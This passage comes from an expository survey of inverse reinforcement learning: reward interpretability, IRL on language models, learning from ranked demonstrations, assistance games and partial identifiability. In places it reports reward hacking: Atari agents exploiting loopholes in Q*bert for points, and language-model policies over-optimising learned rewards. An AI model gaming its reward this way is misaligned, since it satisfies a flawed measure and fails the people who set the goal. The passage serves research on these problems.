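| Enter room R | 5 | 0 |
| Leave room R | −4 | 1 |

A reader can now see that a visit to room R is worth 1 more than a visit to room L. With a potential of −4 for room R, the agent would instead get the reward of 1 for entering the room, which is just as simple and leads to the same choices.

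Jenner and Gleave first tried their method on rewards they had deliberately made confusing. They added either random shaping or shaping based on the distance to the goal to a simple reward in a 10-by-10 grid. The method recovered something close to the original reward in each case.

The method worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences in the grid remained noisy, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Those from AIRL, the adversarial IRL method described earlier, differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't account for the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these methods had not simply learned a complicated but equivalent version of the true reward. So a failed search can still be informative, because it rules out shaping as the only reason a reward looks strange. However, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies but aren't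 equally easy to learn from, so a policy trained on the original might not behave as the simplified version suggests.

### Trade-offs between what-if outcomes

Another approach is to make the reward readable from the start. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), researchers have learned rewards as decision trees or logical statements, but such restrictions can reduce performance.

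Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, use a form meant for doctors' decisions. The reward for a treatment is a weighted sum of its expected effects. If $U$ is the size of a tumour, $Z$ the severity of side effects and $h$ the patient's history, the reward for treatment $a$ is

$$R(h,a) = w_U\,\mathbb{E}\big[U \text{ after } a \mid h\big] + w_Z\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z \text{ after } a \mid h\big].$$

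Both weights should be negative, since doctors want both quantities to be low. If $w_U$ is larger in size, the doctor treats aggressively, and if $w_Z$ is larger, the doctor is more concerned about side effects.

The program has to estimate what would have happened under treatments the patient didn't receive. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so simple averages could make the treatment seem to cause the illness. Bica and colleagues use a model that corrects for this, as long as the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and its outcome. They then search for the weights with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

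In a simulation where the true weights were −0.3 for the tumour and −0.7 for side effects, their method found that the expert cared more about side effects, while a version that ignored the patient's history did not. They also studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The method gave the most weight to temperature, then white blood cell count, which fits medical guidelines. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the alternatives.

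These weights describe how doctors effectively behave, and Bica and colleagues don't assume that doctors make such calculations. Features that occur together are also still a problem. If antibiotics lower a patient's temperature and white cell count by curing an infection, it may be hard to tell from doctors' choices how much they care about each one.

### Rewards written as programs

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. It gives the model demonstrations and examples of random behaviour, and the model writes several programs meant to give high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to the others. To improve them, a search gives the model a program and the states it scored wrongly, asks for a corrected version, and keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of state. In some tasks, the researchers also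 train a policy on the best program and add the states the policy reaches to the negative examples.

They tested GRACE on 20 tasks in a simulated grid of rooms, such as going to a red ball or opening two doors in order. With eight demonstrations per task, agents trained on GRACE's rewards usually succeeded about as often as agents trained on the true reward, or more often. When one reward had to cover many tasks, the success rate was 92%, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. GRACE did worse when the agent had to find a key and open the door of the same colour. The success rate on that task was 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward.

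Some of its programs are easy to follow. In one for setting a phone timer, the agent earns 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the first digits correctly, and 100 when the whole time is right. According to a comment in the code, this counts as success even if the timer hasn't started. Someone who wanted a running timer could spot the problem before training anything. Sapora and colleagues also found programs that ignored the order in which the agent opened two doors, or where it put down the objects it was supposed to sort, and a reader who knew the task could notice these omissions too.

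The program for a simulated one-legged hopper is much less informative because it adds and subtracts multiples of numbered features, so a reader has to look up what "feature 5" measures. Some of its comments are also wrong and would mislead anyone who read only the comments. One describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the code adds $2\min(0,x)$, where $x$ is the feature's value, which is a penalty when $x$ is negative. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of 1 lowers it by 2. The program therefore penalizes negative values slightly more, although its comments describe them as typical of the expert.

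Programs are also poorly suited to rewards that depend on images. Sapora and colleagues point out that it is hard to write code for "navigate to the cat" without a separate tool for recognising cats.

### Have researchers tested readers?

Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own plots, and Sapora and colleagues judged it from the code. Neither group tested whether other people understood the rewards. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way to measure how well a person understands a reward. Sanneman and Shah have since tested simple explanations of weighted-sum rewards on people, measuring how well the explanations worked and how much mental effort they took.

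The best related evidence comes from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study of 124 people with no background in AI. They saw an agent's behaviour with saliency maps, with information about rewards, with both, or with neither. Those who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither. Those who saw only the rewards had the most insight into subtler traits, such as the agent's "paranoia". No single kind of explanation was best in every situation. The study did not test whether people could find a mistake in a reward learned from demonstrations.

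### Reading the goals of a language model

Some researchers use IRL to find out what objective a language model has learned in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid abusive text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then treated each trained model as an expert and tried to recover this reward by searching for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-abusive text above the original model's abusive text.

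They tested the recovered rewards on 500 labelled sentences, half of them abusive, that they had not used for training. The rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. According to an appendix, however, the smaller model's reward recognised 99.2% of the acceptable sentences but only 50% of the abusive ones, which would make its accuracy about 75% rather than 84.15%.

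A recovered reward can match the labels without matching the training reward. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the classifier did. That is useful in a filter for abusive text, but it also shows that they were not faithful copies of the training reward, which would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, so they chose to compare abusive text with non-abusive text. If the goal were unknown, nobody would know which texts to compare.

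As a further check, they retrained the models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's share of abusive outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the original reward. The larger model's share had barely fallen with the original reward, from 23.7% to 22.2%, and fell to 22.3% with the recovered one.

These rewards can't be read like a list of named features. Joselowitz and colleagues argue that a weighted sum shows what a model promotes or suppresses, but their features are the language model's internal activations, which don't have names. They learned more from altering sentences, as Michaud and colleagues did with images. When they removed an insult from one sentence, the original reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the reward recovered from the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. They also compared the 60 versions of the reward that training produced.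 Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised abuse and others mainly rewarded acceptable text.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to make this ambiguity explicit. They update a distribution over the weights in rounds as they compare more pairs of texts, and take a shrinking distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. They also look for prompts on which the plausible rewards disagree, and add irrelevant keywords to see whether the reward becomes less certain, as it should. They then train the original model on the average reward. They report that this reduced abusive text about as much as training on the true reward did, and that their framework also worked for helpfulness.

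The distribution can be misleadingly narrow, because their approximation treats the weights as independent. In the two-door example, the standard deviation of the door's reward $a$ starts at 1 and can't fall below 0.71, however many evenings are observed. But the best approximation that treats $a$ and the room's reward $b$ as independent gives 0.22 after a hundred evenings and 0.02 after ten thousand. The program would then report an almost exact value for $a$, although the data still couldn't separate $a$ from $b$. A language model's internal features often vary together too, so a narrow distribution there could have the same cause.

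### Reading the policy instead

People who want to know what an expert does could learn a readable policy without inferring the expert's goals. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) represents doctors' decisions as a decision tree. Each branching point compares a measurement with a threshold, and each endpoint gives the probability of an action. The tree can change from one visit to the next, depending on a summary of the patient's history.

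They applied this to records of about 1,600 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, to predict when doctors would order a brain scan. The tree recommended no further scans for a patient who already had severe dementia, since a scan would add little to the diagnosis. Five British clinicians scored several models out of 10 for how well they could understand the decisions. The table compares these scores with each model's accuracy, measured as the probability that it ranks a visit with a scan above one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

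| Model | Clinicians' score | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree without patient history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| Regions on a map of possible diagnoses | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| Two IRL methods | not scored | 0.50 and 0.54 |

The clinicians said a tree was closest to how they worked, and that reward functions represented medical thinking less faithfully. But there were only a few clinicians, and they didn't score an actual learned reward. POETREE's accuracy of 0.62 also leaves much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained, and its summary of a patient's history is a list of unnamed numbers.

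Learning a policy doesn't require inferring what the expert wants, so it avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about telling goals from mistakes. A policy is also enough for some kinds of checking. In 8.4% of visits, POETREE predicted with at least 90% confidence that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor didn't. A hospital could review these cases without knowing anyone's reward function. For a task like driving to the airport, though, a complete policy would take much longer to read than the reward.

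Pace and colleagues also studied antibiotics in intensive care, and their tree relied on fever and abnormal white cell counts, much like the reward that Bica and colleagues learned. The tree only describes when doctors prescribe antibiotics, while the reward also implies that they do it to bring these measurements down, so it can be used to make predictions about drugs that aren't in the data. If a new drug lowered fever and white cell counts without curing the infection, a planner using that reward could choose it over an antibiotic.

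## Can a learned reward help a machine do better than the expert, or serve the expert's ends?

A cloned policy is trained to reproduce what the expert did, including the mistakes. A reward function also scores behaviour that nobody demonstrated, so a learner can search for behaviour that scores higher than the expert's. This would be useful when people know what they want but can't demonstrate it well, like someone who wants a tidy kitchen but guides a robot's arm clumsily.

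Suppose the expert in the two-door example values room R at 1 and room L at 0, doesn't care about the doors, and goes right 73.1% of the time. A machine that infers this reward and always picks the better option reaches room R every evening. If the expert's visits to room L were mistakes, the machine raises the average reward from 0.73 to 1. But the recorded evenings would be the same if the expert had good reasons for those visits that the observer couldn't see, as economists assume. In that case, always going to room R is worse than the expert's own choices by about 0.31 an evening.

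The machine doesn't need a learned reward for this improvement, because a clone that always took the expert's most common action would also act correctly every time. A learned reward is more useful when the expert usually does the wrong thing, or when the demonstrations don't include the best behaviour.

### Why ordinary IRL tends to match the expert

Standard IRL often fails in those cases because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Suppose a nervous driver takes every corner at 20 km/h, although the car could safely take them at 40. The IRL loop raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the learner. It therefore raises the reward for 20 and lowers it for 40, so a planner using this reward drives at 20.

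Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), found the same limit in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations achieves a value close to the expert's, so it does almost as well as the expert and "also almost as badly".

They got past this limit by using what the programmer knows about the features. Suppose the programmer knows that more of each feature is better, other things being equal, but not how much each one matters. The weights $w$ are then all at least zero, and we can scale them to add up to 1. The learner picks the policy, or mixture of policies, that solves

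$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big[\mu(\psi) - \mu(\pi_E)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the feature expectation. This is the game from the first section, except that no weight can be negative. Syed and Schapire prove that $v^*$ is never negative. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, $v^*$ is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are. A programmer who doesn't know any of the signs can include each feature together with its negative, but $v^*$ is then zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

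They tested this on a simulated highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and didn't care about collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this rate, while the new algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The new algorithm learned from this expert to drive at medium speed without doing either. But it drove the same way, by these measures, with no expert, so the improvement in that case came from the programmer's knowledge of the features rather than from the demonstrations.

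### Learning from ranked or degraded demonstrations

Programmers often can't list the right features, but people may be able to rank several poor attempts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that uses such rankings to train a neural network to give higher-ranked attempts a higher total reward. T-REX uses the model of preferences described earlier for language models.

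This reward doesn't have to make any of the attempts optimal. If the nervous driver takes a corner at 20, 25 and 30 km/h and ranks the faster attempts higher, a reward that rises steadily with speed fits the ranking and predicts that 40 would be better than any of them. A reward that peaks at 30 also fits, so the method relies on the network learning the simpler trend. The network could also extend that trend too far and predict that 100 would be better than 40.

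For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 attempts by a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score display from the reward network. Comparing short clips instead of whole games gave them thousands of training pairs. A new policy trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generated the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and then makes the clone worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari games, it used five levels of noise, from 2% to 100% random actions, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX assumes that noisier runs are worse, ranks them accordingly, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The learned reward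 is low for whatever becomes more common as the noise increases and is unaffected by whatever stays the same.

The table compares each method with the best demonstration it learned from. The two methods had different demonstrations, so their scores aren't directly comparable with each other.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
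| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat its demonstrations on two simulated walking robots. These were striking results in 2019, when imitation methods such as GAIL usually couldn't match the demonstrations on Atari games. But each score is the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and someone who lacked the true reward couldn't have chosen that way. The demonstrations were also poor, which left a lot of room for improvement.

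Some of the successes had little to do with learning the right reward. In Q*bert, the T-REX reward predicted true scores badly, but the policy still scored points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, the T-REX reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

T-REX worked fairly well with human data. When trained on recordings of novice players, it clearly beat the best recording in three of five games. In another test, online workers ranked the original demonstrations, and 63% to 88% of their pairwise rankings were correct, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

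Brown, Goo and Niekum also gave a condition that guarantees an improvement on the expert, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The expert has to fall short of the best possible policy by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the best one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 per state contributes 2 to this sum. The guarantee is therefore easiest to get with a bad expert.

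Noise can't reveal an error that the expert makes consistently. If the expert always takes a needless detour, the clone does too, and noisier runs complete the detour less often, so the detour looks desirable. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in complicated tasks, more noise may not make performance steadily worse. It also notes that both methods train a policy on a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states the demonstrations didn't cover. It instead proposes estimating how skilled each demonstrator in a mixed dataset is.

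### Wanting coffee for someone else

A machine might also learn a person's reward in order to help that person, which is different from doing the person's task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) give the example of someone whose morning behaviour shows that they want coffee. A robot could learn this by IRL, but we don't want the robot to want coffee itself. They propose that the robot should always aim to maximise the person's reward, and should learn what that reward is from what it observes.

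They also object to IRL's usual assumption that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try.

They therefore describe the situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Both gain if the robot learns $\theta$, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

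In their example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

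In general, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to a total of 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person acting alone would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot infers from an action depends on its model of the person's entire policy. A robot will therefore misinterpret an action meant to teach it if it treats that action as an ordinary demonstration.

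Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best place and stayed there, while teaching demonstrations visited the other good places too. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, a robot using maximum entropy IRL did better after the teaching demonstrations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that a person in a simulated cooking task may do best by waiting, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to mislead the robot about the recipe.

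### When to ask

Uncertainty about the reward also gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose it has to take someone to one of the two rooms, and the room they want is worth 1 and the other 0. By the earlier calculation, the robot is 73.1% sure they want room R after seeing them go right once, so taking them there is worth 0.731 on average. If the person answers truthfully, asking first is worth 1 minus a penalty for asking, so the robot should ask if the penalty is less than 0.269. After seeing the person go right three times, it is about 95% sure, so it should ask only if the penalty is less than about 0.05.

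Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their program lists several things a user might mean, weighs how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the answer should improve its action enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

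They tested it on household cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the program asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped. Language models played the users in all these tests.

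*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with real people building houses in the game Minecraft. The assistant could not see the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. It predicts the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for a helpful action. With a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3% and reduced them to 241.

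Real participants gave the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. However, the imitating assistant had only nine sessions with a human helper to copy, while the new one could practise as much as it needed with a simulated person.

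This practice depended on a realistic simulation. Simulated people who only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those cloned from human behaviour predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. The best assistants practised with a combination of the two, in which a planner started from the cloned policy.

### Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

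A learner that tries to beat the expert has to do things the expert didn't do, and the learned reward is least reliable for those. Strong optimisation makes this worse, because a search for the plan with the highest predicted reward finds plans whose reward is overestimated as well as plans that are good.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in the learned reward are independent with the same distribution. On average, the plan with the highest predicted reward has a predicted value of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3. Searching through more plans widens this gap, although the true value still rises. If the errors are larger for more unusual plans, the true value can start to fall as the search grows, which researchers call over-optimisation.

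The best measurements come from language models with rewards learned from preferences. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As a policy moved further from its starting point to maximise a smaller model's reward, its reward from the large model rose at first and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more data helps. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Let $K$ be the policy's divergence from its starting point, a standard measure of how much its probabilities have changed. In their model, the policy can't improve the true reward by more than

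$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

To test this, they trained reward models on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Either way, the reward rises very slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. The experiments again used a large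 model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also get worse when they move too far from the original model.

The usual remedy is to limit how far the policy can move. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on $K$ proportional to $\log M$. Combining several reward models or deliberately underestimating uncertain rewards also reduces over-optimisation. But these remedies keep the learner closer to behaviour it has already seen, which limits how far it can surpass the expert.

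Supporters of assistance games would reply that a robot should stay uncertain about the reward and keep learning. This helps while the person can still correct the robot. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot has to act alone, it does best to plan with the average of the rewards it considers possible, as in Lazzati and Metelli's method. That average still contains any error that all the candidate rewards share.

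### Would unlimited data solve the problem?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that inferring people's goals would be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to use it to produce any reasonable account of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved.

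His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine mimic them. To do better, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to determine which parts of their behaviour to drop. In the two-door example, the machine has to determine whether the visits to room L were mistakes, and it can't do that by predicting behaviour more accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point formally in their impossibility result, covered earlier.

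The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from some random noise. Christiano thinks this can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. He also doubts that there is always a fact about what a "perfect" version of a person would do.

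Some researchers have responded by building more realistic models of mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), model people who plan only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their program can therefore infer what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates a user's cognitive limits, such as poor memory, and uses the estimate to decide when to step in. With these models, a machine can sometimes separate goals from mistakes, but the designers had to decide in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. The models fit within Christiano's exception for narrow domains, as does the Minecraft study, in which the researchers gave each participant a plan to build and so knew exactly what the person wanted.

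Another reply is to collect other kinds of evidence. People can often recognise a better performance than they can produce, which is why rankings helped T-REX. But the online workers' rankings contained mistakes too, so someone still has to decide which judgements to trust. Asking people what they want has the same weakness, because even in Christiano's imaginary table, which contains the person's answer to every question, some of the answers would be wrong.

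A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, the machine could protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. In the two-door example, that might mean holding both doors open.

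## Why can a reward learned for one purpose fail another?

Every reward that fits the demonstrations is good enough for some uses and misleading for others. Which uses are safe depends partly on what the demonstrations don't determine about the reward, and partly on whether the use requires a particular form of reward, such as one people can read.

### What the data leave open and what a use can tolerate

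Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to check whether a source of data is good enough for a given use. Let $f$ be the function that turns a reward into data, such as the policy a soft-optimal expert would follow in a particular hallway. With unlimited data, a learner can find a reward $r'$ with $f(r') = f(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, but it can't tell which of the rewards with this property is the true one. This is the ambiguity of the data source. Let $g$ be the function that turns a reward into whatever the user wants from it, such as the best policy for another hallway. The user can accept any $r'$ with $g(r') = g(r^*)$, and this is the tolerance of the use. The data are sufficient if every reward that fits them is also acceptable:

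$$f(r') = f(r^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r') = g(r^*).$$

If the condition fails, neither more data of the same kind nor any processing of the data will help. For example, if the value function $Q$ doesn't determine the reward precisely enough for some purpose, neither does any policy computed from $Q$.

If a user only wants the best policy for the expert's own environment, demonstrations from an optimal or soft-optimal expert are enough. So are comparisons between trajectories by people who make occasional mistakes. Comparisons without any mistakes may not be enough. If someone always ranks outcome A above B and B above C, a learner knows the order, but not whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. It therefore can't choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, how often they make them also shows how far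 apart the outcomes are.

### When the dynamics change

The result is much more pessimistic when the reward will be used under new dynamics. Skalse and colleagues let the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the right door leads to room R 90% of the time and to room L otherwise. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for reaching rooms R and L through this door. The expert's choices depend only on the average, $0.9x + 0.1y$. If the true values of $(x, y)$ are $(1, 0)$, the average is 0.9, but $(0, 9)$ and $(2, -9)$ give the same average. If someone then changes the odds to fifty-fifty, the average becomes 0.5 under the true reward, 4.5 under $(0, 9)$ and −3.5 under $(2, -9)$.

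The general theorem covers every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Whatever expected rewards we choose for these pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces them all and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof treats each pair's old and new transition probabilities as two vectors. Because the vectors differ and each sums to 1, neither is a multiple of the other, so the two equations for the rewards always have a solution.

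The change in dynamics can be arbitrarily small, but the smaller it is, the larger the rewards must be. If the chance of reaching room L rises from 10% to 11%, $y$ would have to exceed $x$ by 100 to raise the average by 1. The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, although some potential shaping usually remains. But this restriction helps only if it holds for the true reward. A safer remedy is to combine sources with different ambiguities, such as demonstrations from two layouts, because the combination is less ambiguous than either source.

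### Scoring the two-door rewards

Suppose the expert in the original hallway prefers room R by 1 and doesn't care about the doors. Let $a$ be the right door's advantage and $b$ be room R's. The three rewards from the earlier sections all fit the recorded evenings.

| Reward | Imitates the expert | Forecasts the effect of a fixed bonus | Transfers after the rooms swap | Motive a reader would infer |
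|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, $b = 1$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likes room R |
| $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | Yes | Yes | No | Likes the right door |
| $a = 3$, $b = -2$ | Yes | Yes | No | Likes room L, dislikes the left door |

The demonstrations determine $a + b$, which is all we need to imitate the demonstrator or predict the effect of a fixed bonus for the right door. Predicting behaviour after the swap requires $a - b$, and an explanation requires $a$ and $b$ separately.

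### Rewards that are easy to learn from

Under Skalse and colleagues' condition, two rewards are interchangeable if they lead to the same result in the end, but one may be harder to learn from. A reward that comes only at the goal gives a beginner no guidance until the learner happens to reach it, and shaping can add feedback at every step. The extreme case is $r = \log \pi_E$, which gives feedback on every action but, as explained earlier, transfers no better than a clone. Fu and colleagues call this reward "heavily entangled" with the environment in which the expert acted.

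Potential shaping alone doesn't prevent transfer. A bonus of 1 for entering room R and a penalty of 1 for leaving it cancel out whichever door leads there. The problem arises when a program learns the reward as a function of state and action only, because it can then record the bonus only as "1 for taking the right door". That is equivalent as long as the right door leads to room R. After the swap, the agent still receives the bonus for taking the right door, but it receives the penalty only if it takes the left door, which now leads to room R, so the two no longer cancel.

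Shaping also makes a reward harder to understand, so Jenner and Gleave search for a simpler equivalent before showing a reward to anyone. A programmer who knows the goal can avoid this conflict by adding the shaping only during training and keeping the plain reward for readers and new environments. AIRL is designed to separate the two in a similar way, by learning the reward and the shaping in different networks.

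A correct reward can also work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies language models trained on a learned reward. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, training has little signal and the true reward rises slowly. Accuracy is usually measured by how often the reward model ranks the better answer higher, regardless of how far apart the scores are, so a more accurate model can be worse for training. The spread of scores also depends on which answers a policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

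### A perfect policy with an empty reward

GAIL can produce a perfect policy and leave no usable reward. As the first section described, its discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert instead of the learner. In a single hallway, the ideal estimate is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(a \mid s) + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

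If we use this expression as the reward, it depends on the learner's current policy $\pi$ as well as on the expert. It is really a correction to what the learner is doing now. Suppose the expert goes right 73.1% of the time:

| Learner goes right | Reward for right | Reward for left | A new soft-optimal learner would go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | −0.62 | 73.1% |
| 90% | −0.21 | 0.99 | 23.2% |
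| 73.1% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last column shows what would happen if a new learner trained on the reward saved at that point. When the first learner matches the expert exactly, the saved reward is zero everywhere, so the new learner chooses at random.

Real discriminators seldom reach this ideal point, but they are no better as rewards. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes how they keep changing during training, so the learner often gets constant or arbitrarily changing rewards. A discriminator that becomes too good gives everything the learner does a probability near zero. The logarithm of that probability is a huge negative number, which doesn't help the learner tell which actions were better.

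*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) points out that users of adversarial imitation therefore throw the reward away after training. Its own method also trains a discriminator, but only to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. It then uses these estimates to adjust a separate reward function, which should lead a new learner to the expert's behaviour. AIRL avoids the problem because it learns a separate function that doesn't vanish when the discriminator reaches one half.

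Even with AIRL, the best settings for imitation aren't the best for transfer. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic (SAC) transferred badly, as the section on changed dynamics described, but Zhang and colleagues recommend SAC for imitation. On four simulated walking and swimming tasks, AIRL with SAC and extra policy updates learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's score. They also tried an algorithm that reuses data efficiently, as SAC does, but has no bonus for randomness. Its gradients tended to vanish during imitation, so it didn't combine efficient imitation with good transfer.

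### Restrictions on the reward

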